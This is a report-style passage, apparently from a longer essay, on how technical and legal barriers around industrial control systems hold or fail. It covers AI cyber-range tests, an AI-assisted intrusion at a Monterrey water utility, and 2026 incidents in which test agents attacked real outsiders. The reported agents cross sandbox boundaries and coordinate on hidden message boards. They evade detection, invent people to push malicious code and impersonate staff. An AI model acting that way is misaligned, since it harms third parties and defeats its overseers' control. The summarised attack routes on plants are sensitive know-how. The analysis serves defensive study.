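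In April AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the range's office sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI notes that such a jump does not always require a new model release. A plant that tested its defences against a particular model in April could therefore have had an outdated result a month later, even if the model's name had not changed.

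Both ranges are small and undefended. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody watches for intruders, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Cooling Tower had no equivalent of the security software that stopped the attackers' program at the larger Polish heating plant. The result is evidence that an agent can sometimes work through a small industrial network by itself if nobody interferes, but it does not show how the agent would fare against staff who cut its connection after the first failed login.

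AISI then built a harder range with the US security company SpecterOps. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately administered corporate, management and research sections. Its designers planted no route for the attacker to find. The agent started without a valid account and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

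Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results that AISI published on 1 December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

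Zero Energy is an office network with no industrial equipment, so it tests segmentation within IT, not the division between IT and OT. Its computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI switched off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and also disabled the models' own safeguards.

A misconfigured router in the range also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore better evidence about the inner barriers than about the outermost one. Similarly, in the real cases from Poland, a setting that nobody had examined opened a way around a working firewall.

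Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks by themselves, given the security practices his agency commonly finds. He expects models that anyone can download to have comparable skills during 2027. AISI estimates that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months.

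### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real industrial equipment and published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, is set up like a manufacturing plant, with working controllers, a motor drive, a robotic arm, and the software operators use to monitor and control the machinery. The network has separate corporate, intermediate and production zones, much like the Purdue model.

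The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that one run went from first breaching the outer boundary to acting among the production controls in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. The testers had told the models which network address ranges to work in but had given them no engineering documents.

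InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), an article in the Greek trade press, reports that firewalls, segmentation and protective software on individual computers delayed some actions and blocked others. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, the model could not start a motor remotely because a setting reserved control of the motor for people beside it. The key switch in Saudi Arabia could have given similar protection. The models often got past obstacles by trying another method or route.

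The most useful route they found was through a single gateway, a computer that passed data between the operators' software and the equipment. The gateway already had authorised connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller that the model had identified. An intruder who controlled it would not have had to defeat the boundary around each device. At the Polish wind farms, a gateway that separated the subnetworks created the same problem.

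The model also worked out that it could use the gateway to send commands to the controllers while giving operators false readings, as the attackers at Natanz did in their valve attack. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model only inferred this and that the test did not deceive a real operator. The model did take over the control room's full screen, but that is much easier to notice than a pressure gauge that reads slightly low.

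A person had to approve every use of a security flaw and every action that could move equipment, so it is hard to say how the models would have done alone. The testers wanted the attacks to proceed and had little reason to refuse a sensible step, but they might have kept a run from failing by rejecting a bad one. A criminal using the same model could give the same approvals. The test is therefore closer to a skilled assistant working for a human attacker than to an AI system acting for itself.

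Booz Allen also earns money from fear of such attacks. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* counts ten of the twenty largest pharmaceutical companies among the firm's clients, and its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* presents the Chantilly laboratory as part of what the firm offers customers. The firm had published a separate report on AI attackers, which ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* covered alongside a new defensive product from the firm. Booz Allen chose the objectives and designed the plant for the October tests, and it withheld the names of the two models, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. The finding that the models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own commands is the easiest to believe, because human attackers in Poland succeeded by exploiting the same weaknesses.

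Another security company, Frenos, tested only whether models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time. But some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. If a plan assumes access to the control network, it doesn't show that the model could get past the network boundary.

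### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Researchers at the security company Gambit recovered much of the material the intruder had used and asked Dragos to examine one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

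The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and improve the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and report on it in Spanish. In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to find out what was there. Claude found a server that connected the office systems to the industrial ones and identified it as a way towards the water system's controls. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial equipment, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had meant to attack such equipment or knew much about it.

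Here the AI tools supplied knowledge that the human attacker lacked. Someone stealing records may overlook an industrial server because they don't recognise it, which gives the utility some unintended protection. A general-purpose model can remove that protection because its training covers both databases and pumps.

The server's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos saw no further evidence of the intruder breaching the control systems.

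The attempt failed because the password was neither the factory setting nor easy to guess from what the intruder had stolen. Segmentation had not kept the intruder away from the login page, which was reachable from the compromised office network. At the Ukrainian companies in 2015, a password alone failed to protect the remote connection, because the attackers had spent months collecting working passwords. The Monterrey intruder apparently gave up on the water system after the failed logins and went on stealing data, but someone determined to reach the pumps might have waited for an engineer to log in.

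Dragos stresses that Claude used well-known techniques and showed no new ability against industrial equipment. Claude contributed speed, writing and revising in hours tools that would normally have taken days or weeks. Dragos concludes that plants still need firewalls and good passwords but must also monitor their control networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, though E-ISAC and SANS drew much the same lesson from Ukraine.

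### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

In the laboratory factory and at Monterrey, a person had chosen the target. In several other cases in 2026, agents targeted organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Most of these agents were taking tests at the time, and where a boundary failed, it was the edge of the test environment.

| Case | State of the boundary | What the agents were trying to do | Who noticed |
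|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | Unclear | Share answers to a timed test | A moderator of the wiki |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Misconfigured | Complete security exercises | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, July | Defeated | Learn how a test's scoring worked | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| AISI's tests, July | Absent, because testers had allowed internet access | Solve a security challenge | AISI's security staff |
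| Epoch AI, October | Partly defeated | Get answers to problems that didn't exist | Epoch AI's staff |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet.

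OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

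Before they reached Hugging Face's own defences, the agents defeated two barriers, one that separated them from the internet and one that separated them from each other. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by an employee of a security company, reports that they exploited shared infrastructure. The intruders in Poland similarly moved from a wind farm to a heating plant through a private mobile network that both sites used. Separate copies of one model, like those in the hospital and the grid company, might therefore coordinate through something they can both reach, even if nobody connects them.

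METR's account focuses on 7 to 13 July and leaves out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the investigation.

Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the message board as the work of several AI "civilizations", and that critics accused him of drawing attention away from OpenAI's lax security and monitoring. If the security was poor, the case shows that agents can cross a weak boundary, as human attackers often do. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The critics and the researchers could both be right, since a stronger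 boundary might have stopped these agents but could still fail against more capable ones.

#### A wiki and three organisations

An earlier case became public only in September. In the spring, thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a little-visited German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Some messages gave advice on avoiding detection. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator found the messages in June and started deleting them, and that the agents responded by creating backup pages. Volunteers later found other websites where agents had left messages.

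The developer Simon Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without telling the public. The moderator therefore dealt with the agents before anyone outside OpenAI could have warned him what they were. Other website owners may still not know that agents used their sites this way, so there are probably more cases than have been published.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during security exercises, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, adds that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Setup errors had left internet access open, so the models did not have to break out, and their instructions described the exercise as a simulation.

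That error undermined two protections at once, because both relied on the person who set up the test. Without a network barrier, the models could attack real computers, and the instructions weakened any tendency to avoid doing so. A model trained not to break into real companies may do it anyway if its instructions imply that none of the companies is real.

OpenAI disclosed two more cases on 5 August, both in test environments run by other companies. In one of them an agent broke into a real website, according to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

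#### AISI's own incident

The same day, AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* is the only account of these cases that also reports how often agents behaved as intended. AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

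AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It does not call what happened an escape, because the agents reached outsiders through the access they had been given and never tried to break out of the part of AISI's computers where they were running. AISI had given earlier models internet access too, and admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

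In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing the accounts the agent had created, and later agents found and used them.

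AISI concludes that the agents did this to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI cannot say with confidence when the agents understood that these people were real.

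The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI believes that nobody came to harm, but writes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, through people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. For example, an outsider who suspected that the code was malicious opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment.

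Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators wondered whether the companies had disclosed their incidents to advertise how powerful their models were. That explanation fits AISI poorly, since it sells no models and had to admit its own mistake. It also doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, in which the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had identified its agents as the cause.

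#### Epoch AI

In October, after these disclosures, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's website for administrators' login details. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath. A company called Trajectory Labs was testing how the agents would react to an impossible task. It had told them to get the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly instructed them never to give up. According to *Niewinny asystent?*, an account by the Polish technology site Geekweek, the agents got round successive network blocks and set up a shared board to exchange methods.

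Epoch AI's staff noticed the traffic and opened a "hotline" through which the agents could write to them. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, posing in some as Epoch employees or as auditors who needed the data. They also sent more than 36,000 requests to a decoy that looked like part of Epoch's systems. Trajectory Labs suspended all its security tests on 2 November.

Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI did not verify this. The model's built-in safeguards were on, unlike those in AISI's tests, so disabled safeguards cannot explain every case. The instruction never to give up may explain much of this case. A company is unlikely to give an agent an impossible task on purpose but could easily do so by accident, for example by asking for a file that someone had deleted.

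#### New guidance for test environments

By then American agencies had started to respond. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes guidance from CISA, the National Security Agency and others on how developers should secure test environments. The guidance is voluntary, like the agencies' earlier advice on AI in control systems. AISI now plans to limit internet access to what a test needs and to monitor agents while they work. Its staff had found the problem through monitoring designed for something else.

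### Short tasks and lasting power

The agents in these tests only partly fit the description of a misaligned system. No developer had intended an agent to invent people or break into a website, and *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the US security think tank IST, stresses that nobody had authorised such actions. But the agents attacked outsiders to complete tasks they had been given, and there is no sign that they wanted access to these organisations for anything beyond the test.

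This is some evidence that an AI system does not need large ambitions to try to get past a barrier. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents stayed within the test's scope, which fits Thorstad's point that an agent might pass up useful power. The other ten runs are a reason not to rely on such restraint, because a barrier around a system that runs thousands of times has to hold in the rare run too.

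None of these agents is known to have turned access in one domain into lasting power in another. They moved from a test to a company's servers or a public website, all of which are IT. The cases in which AI models moved industrial equipment took place in a laboratory, with human approval. At Monterrey, a human directed the attack on a real utility, and the models failed to reach the controls. So far, no public case involves an agent that both chose its own target and crossed into OT.

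Some of what the agents did outlasted a single run. Messages on the German wiki explained how to preserve information after an agent shut down, and AISI's later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left. These messages and accounts were on other people's websites, and the owners could delete them once they found them. An agent that had obtained money or rented its own computers would have been harder to remove, but investigators have not reported any agent doing either.

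The short length of the tasks may be one reason. An agent with hours or days to solve a challenge gains little from power it could use next month. The utility's trading agent would work for years, and early knowledge of outages would help it every week. Tests of hacking skill are weak evidence of how an agent with a job like that would behave, and companies have run few such agents for long enough to find out.

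## Why barriers held or failed across the cases

The answers below cover the cases in which people or companies tested a barrier.

| Case | What the barrier separated | Who tried to cross it | Route across | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, from 2007 | Centrifuge controls and outside networks | Probably the US and Israel | People carrying infected drives or files | Spare centrifuges; the attackers' restraint |
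| Ukraine, 2015 | Breaker controls and office network | Russian state actors, according to the US | Stolen passwords | Crews working breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Substation controls and office network | Probably the same group | Not public | Manual control |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Safety controllers and everything else | Attackers linked to a Russian institute | Maintenance link; key left in the wrong position | Automatic shutdown |
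| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Substation equipment and the internet | Disputed | Exposed gateway; default passwords | Possibly the serial links |
| Larger Polish heating plant, 2025 | Internal systems and the internet | Disputed | Stored login details | Security software on each computer |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Control network and outside networks | Disputed | Shared mobile network; default password | Controller backups |
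| US water utilities, 2026 | Usually nothing | Not established | Controllers open to the internet | Manual operation |
| British power plant, 2026 | Unknown | Not established | Unknown | Unknown |
| Maersk, 2017 | Very little | Russian military, according to the US | Supplier's update, then dependence | Improvised manual work |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Pipeline controls and office network | Criminals | Leaked password, then a precautionary shutdown or dependence | Restart after five days |
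| US grid staff and traders | Outage news and trading | Utilities | Staff sharing information | Penalties |
| US banks and securities, 1933–1999 | Deposits and underwriting | Banks | Generous rulings, then repeal | Revenue caps; rivals' lawsuits |
| Goldman Sachs and Metro | Banking and commerce | Goldman Sachs | Legal exception | The metal exchange's new rules |
| JPMorgan's electricity bids | Banking and commerce | JPMorgan | Permitted bids | Little at the time; later a penalty and a trading ban |
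| Britain's ring-fence | Retail deposits and investment banking | Banks | Exemptions and a proposed allowance | A proposed cap |
| AT&T, 1956–1982 | Telephones and other businesses | AT&T | Wider reading of the decree, then a settlement | The court |
| Regional telephone companies, 1984–1996 | Local service and nearby markets | The companies | Waivers, then a new law | The judge's review of each request |
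| Coal railways, from 1906 | Carrying coal and owning it | Railways | Narrow reading of the law | Later rulings |
| Utility groups, 1935–2005 | One utility system and other businesses | Holding companies | Repeal | Forced sales |

In most of the attacks on computers, whatever limited the damage was not the barrier that the attackers had crossed.

### Routes that recur

Passwords or other login details were part of the route in five of the table's nine computer attacks whose route is public. Some attackers stole them, and others used factory settings that nobody had changed. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which announces the security company's annual review, reports that compromised logins for VPNs or jump hosts played a part in 73% of all the incidents Dragos has ever responded to. Companies install those devices to guard the boundary, but an intruder with a working password can use them just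 as an employee would.

A utility can change a default password in minutes. Permitted channels are harder to secure because the owner needs them open and can only restrict or monitor them. Engineers at the Saudi plant could not have maintained the safety controllers without a link to them, and a power market could not run without bids from companies like JPMorgan.

Suppliers often work on both sides of a barrier. The accounting program that infected Maersk, the contractors who probably carried malware into Natanz and the mobile network used in the smaller Polish attack all served several customers. A customer can maintain its own boundary well and still be attacked through a supplier. Only a fifth of the organisations in a 2026 SANS Institute survey had a fully working programme for managing such risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations,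 SANS Finds* (2026).

People with legitimate access can defeat a barrier deliberately, as the Dutch agent reportedly did at Natanz, or through carelessness, as when somebody in Saudi Arabia left the key in the wrong position. Benjamin Bachmann, who runs information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, thinks companies blame people too readily. He argues in Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths* that if clicking a link can stop a turbine, the design is at fault. Better design is a good answer to carelessness, but it helps less against an agent whose job includes entering the plant.

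When power crosses a boundary through dependence or a legal exception, an inspector will find no breach there. Maersk's cranes stopped because their operators lacked information, and Goldman Sachs bought its warehouses under a power that Congress had granted. To find these routes, somebody has to ask what the equipment needs to run or what the law allows.

### What kept the damage down

Manual work helped in more cases than anything else. It restored power in Ukraine twice, kept some US water systems running and moved much of Maersk's cargo. But many plants may not be able to rely on it for long. In a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, reported in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, 34% said they partly could and 40% did not know.

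A smaller group of security chiefs answered the same survey with much more confidence. All of them expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office systems completely. Most (62%) expected to manage temporarily on manual controls, and the other 38% expected to run indefinitely with the control systems disconnected from everything else. Yet only 58% of their organisations' planning exercises required plant managers, engineers or operators to attend. Skill is also concentrated in very few people, since 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe risk.

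Safe shutdown protected the Saudi plant, where the safety controllers stopped the process after the attackers' mistake. At Colonial Pipeline, stopping may have protected the equipment, but it also caused the fuel shortage. Bachmann warns that if a company's only response is to halt production, an attacker can trigger that response without breaking anything. He calls this "a free denial-of-service button". His alternative is degraded operation, in which the plant runs safely at partial capacity while staff clean the remaining systems.

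Differences in equipment limited where some attacks could do damage. Stuxnet infected computers around the world but was built to damage only equipment that matched its target. Dragos' chief executive told reporters in Tokyo that, from the 1980s until about 2021, infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each physical attack separately. Substations in Washington and Tokyo, for example, used different equipment and communicated differently, according to Head Topics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも* (2026). His dates imply that this protection has since weakened. The Polish farms were an easier target partly because many used the same controllers, often with the same factory passwords.

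Physical distance helps people who are at the machine, such as a repair crew at a Ukrainian substation. But it slows repairs at sites without staff, such as many of the Polish substations.

Independent supervisors were most useful against companies. The metal exchange shortened Metro's queues after Goldman Sachs' internal safeguards had failed to, and Judge Greene could refuse a telephone company's request before the company entered a market. Supervisors who act only after the event can do little more than punish it and discourage a repeat. FERC, for example, settled with JPMorgan in July 2013, after the bidding covered by the settlement had ended.

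### Failed attempts and quiet successes

The table cannot show how often barriers fail, because a pipeline shutdown is much more likely to make the news than a firewall blocking an intruder. Suppose 1,000 intruders try to cross similar boundaries and 50 succeed, so the boundaries fail 5% of the time. If half of the breaches but only 1% of the blocked attempts become public, the public record will contain 25 breaches and about 10 blocked attempts. Anyone counting from that record would conclude that the boundaries fail about 70% of the time.

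The water utility in Monterrey is one of the few published cases in which a password stopped the intruder, and it became public only because researchers recovered the intruder's files. Security companies count some failed attempts in bulk. In the third quarter of 2026, Kaspersky's software blocked malicious objects on 19.17% of the industrial control computers it monitors, and on 22.71% of those in the electricity industry, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского»: количество промышленных киберугроз в мире выросло сразу в шести секторах* (2026). Evgeny Goncharov, who leads the Kaspersky team, argues that the figure should be zero, because anything the software blocks on a control computer has already passed the outer boundary.

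The figure covers computers belonging to Kaspersky's customers, and the main sources of infection were the internet, email, removable drives and shared folders. Much of what the software blocked was probably ordinary malware not aimed at a plant. The figure is therefore better evidence that malware gets past plants' boundaries than that attempts at sabotage failed.

Many successful intrusions also stay out of the news, which biases the record the other way. The SANS Institute (2021) wrote that public sources "grossly underreport" industrial incidents and that only high-profile ones such as Colonial Pipeline make headlines. In its survey that year, 48% of respondents did not know whether they had experienced an incident. The published cases probably overrepresent dramatic crossings relative to minor crossings and failed attempts.

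Failed attempts to get past legal barriers are much easier to count than breaches inside a company. The attempts were already public when Walmart withdrew its application for a bank and when Greene refused to lift a restriction, but a grid engineer's remark to a trader may leave no trace.

### How often the boundary is incomplete

Inspections avoid part of this bias, since an inspector can examine a boundary that nobody has attacked. In May 2011 Sean McGurk, of the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that in hundreds of such assessments his teams had never found a company whose control network was separate from its business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

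Some of the connections had trivial purposes. FedScoop reports that McGurk later gave the example of a printer that both networks shared to save time and money. His figures come from companies that asked for help, some of them because they already had an intruder. The department had carried out only 75 assessments in the preceding year. Companies with good boundaries may have had less reason to ask for help, but it is still striking that none of the companies assessed had full separation.

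Recent figures use different measures, so they cannot show whether separation has improved since 2011:

- The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*. OT devices often shared a segment with other company equipment. This is a share of segments, so it does not mean that 13% of companies had good boundaries.
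- Dragos found poor separation between IT and OT in 81% of its assessments, and adequate monitoring of the control network in only 46%. In 56% of its test intrusions, the testers misused tools already on the network without setting off an alert.

Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) draws its figures from the company's work for customers. Companies that pay for an assessment may be unusually worried or careful, and Dragos sells the monitoring that it finds missing. The 73% figure for compromised logins describes companies that had an incident, so it does not show how likely a typical VPN is to let an intruder in.

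In the 2026 SANS survey, 34% of companies reported an incident affecting industrial systems in the past year, up from 22% in 2025. The most common types, according to Infosecurity Magazine, were ransomware and the compromise of logins shared between IT and OT, at 31% each. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) found that half of all incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. CPO Magazine's *When IT Becomes the Threat* cites a SANS survey that tied 58% of OT breaches to a compromise of IT.

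The rise from 22% to 34% in the SANS survey may partly reflect a change in who answered, since the 2025 survey had 330 respondents and the 2026 survey had more than twice as many. The wording matters too. *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has*, published by the security company Claroty in October 2026, reports that 58% of the 2,000 business and technology leaders surveyed had suffered an attack affecting their operations, far above the SANS figure for the same year. Claroty also sponsored the SANS survey, according to its *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), so sponsorship alone can't explain the gap.

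All of these sources find that operational technology (OT) often lacks a complete boundary and that many incidents involve office systems or remote access, but we can't reliably estimate from any of them how likely a particular barrier is to fail.

### Several barriers with one weakness

Companies often use several barriers in the hope that one will hold if another fails. This helps more when the barriers fail for separate reasons. Suppose an intruder has to pass an office firewall, a jump host and a controller's password, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the intruder gets past all three in 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

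In practice, the same administrator's password may open both the firewall and the jump host, or one supplier may maintain all three. Reliability engineers allow for common-cause failure with the beta-factor model. It splits each barrier's failures into those that happen separately and a share, called beta (β), that hits every barrier at once. If each of *n* barriers fails with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

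βq + ((1 − β)q)<sup>n</sup>

If three barriers each have a failure rate of 10% and beta is one tenth, shared failures add 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, to the chance that all three fail. Separate failures add 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.07%, nearly eleven times the 0.1% expected if the barriers were independent. More than nine tenths of that total comes from the shared weakness.

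An intruder can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 63% over 100 attempts. The next table combines the two calculations.

| Barriers | Share of failures in common | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
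| Three | None | 0.1% | 10% |
| Three | One tenth | 1.07% | 66% |
| Four | One tenth | 1.01% | 64% |
| Three | One twentieth | 0.59% | 44% |

Adding a fourth barrier with the weakness the other three share makes almost no difference. Halving that weakness helps much more, and may cost less than another firewall if it only means giving each device its own administrator account.

The 10% failure rate and the values of beta are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for these barriers. The model assumes that a shared failure defeats every barrier, but a stolen password might open only two of the three. It also treats failures as chance events, but an intruder looks for the shared weakness, as the attackers did when they took over the single gateway at each Polish farm. Beta could therefore be much higher for attacks than for accidents.

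The calculation for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier ones. But if a plant either uses a default password or doesn't, trying that password there 100 times works no better than trying it once. Attempts at 100 different plants are closer to independent, although plants with the same supplier may also have the same password. Attackers can also learn from each failure, which raises their chances in later attempts.

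Defenders can also respond. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of alerting staff, who then shut the intruder out for good. The intruder's overall chance of success falls from 63% to about 9%, because detection is ten times as likely as success to end the series. A good boundary and good monitoring therefore support each other. In a post promoting its courses, the SANS Institute writes that the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in well-structured networks, though it gives no counts. But companies in the 2026 survey detected only 41% of incidents within a day, down from more than half in each of the two preceding years, according to Help Net Security.

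### How technical and legal barriers decay

Both kinds of barrier weaken because crossing them is useful, though they otherwise weaken in quite different ways. An engineer adds a modem to avoid a long drive, and a bank asks for an exception so it can offer what its competitors offer.

A technical barrier can fail quickly. Bachmann says that an air gap typically lasts until someone forgets a mobile data stick in a cabinet. The plant may have no record of the new connection. Christopher reports that 31% of respondents to the 2025 survey had no formal central inventory of remote connections to their control systems. In its review for 2019, Dragos found that network diagrams were missing or wrong in 51% of the incidents it responded to. An intruder who searches the network may therefore find a new connection before the network's owner does.

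Legal barriers usually weaken over years, and the changes are public. The Fed took nine years to raise its limit on banks' securities revenue from 5% to 25%, and AT&T's first decree lasted 26 years. Competitors read the rulings and have a reason to object, as IBM did over one of AT&T's terminals. Each change tends to be partial, so opponents can act before the next one. But an old clause can suddenly matter far more, as the 1999 exception for commodities did when Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies.

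A legal barrier can also weaken while its wording stays the same. Staff may stop taking a rule against sharing outage news seriously, or a regulator may inspect less often. Competitors cannot see this from outside, and the company may not notice either unless it checks what its employees do. A firewall can also weaken unnoticed if nobody reviews its settings.

Laws can slow the decay of technical barriers by requiring inspections. In the 2025 SANS survey, sites under mandatory security rules had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. This is weak evidence that rules do more to limit damage than to keep intruders out. About 73 of the 330 respondents reported an incident, and only 8% of incidents posed a risk to safety or reliability, so the comparison of safety effects may rest on about six cases. Regulated sites may also be larger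 and better funded.

Technical barriers are quicker to repair than legal ones once someone has found the fault. A plant can unplug a modem the same day, unless it has come to depend on the connection. Companies that use a legal gap have time to build businesses around it, which gives them a reason to defend it. Congress took 14 years to bring companies that owned a single bank under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, and in 2016 the Fed was still asking Congress to close gaps that dated from 1999.

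## Whether the human record carries over to AI

Nearly every adversary that tested these barriers was a person or an organisation run by people. One argument holds that their record therefore makes barriers look stronger than they would be against AI:

1. Barriers have held partly because few people had the skill to cross them.
2. Intruders worked at human speed, which gave defenders time to react.
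3. Many barriers put different people on each side, who could refuse or report an improper request.
4. Many adversaries feared punishment.
5. An AI system may have none of these limits.
6. Barriers will therefore protect less against such a system than they did against people.

How far the conclusion follows depends on how much each limit contributed in the past, which differs from one barrier to another.

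### Skill, speed and punishment

Scarce skill mattered most at Natanz, where the attackers may have needed five to ten core developers for six months. Such skill is becoming easier to obtain, as AISI's tests and the intrusion at Monterrey suggest. But the attackers at the Polish wind farms relied mainly on exposed login pages and factory passwords, which take little skill to exploit. At such sites, AI would mostly let attackers try more places at once. A well-defended plant with unusual equipment would lose more protection, because it was protected partly by how few outsiders understood it.

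Speed matters because segmentation most often helped by delaying intruders. The intruders in Ukraine spent at least six months in the companies' systems, while one of Booz Allen's test runs went from the outer boundary to the production controllers in about 16 minutes. The intruders in Ukraine may have waited by choice, so the gap in ability is probably smaller than the gap between those times. Still, staff who have minutes to respond need automatic alarms and permission to act on them immediately. In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises where participants responded to a loss of control at an AI laboratory, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

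Some barriers take an AI system as long to cross as they take people. Malware on a USB stick moves only when somebody carries the stick, and a judge does not rule faster because an AI system wrote the petition. Legal barriers are still at risk because an AI agent may find gaps in the rules faster than officials can close them. For example, it could try far more bidding strategies than JPMorgan did.

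Fear of punishment explains much less of the record of technical barriers than of legal ones. Investigators linked many of the attacks on industrial equipment to governments, whose hackers seldom face a foreign court. Legal barriers can still work through fines on the company that runs an AI agent, but only if the company can tell what the agent is doing and stop it.

### One model on both sides of a barrier

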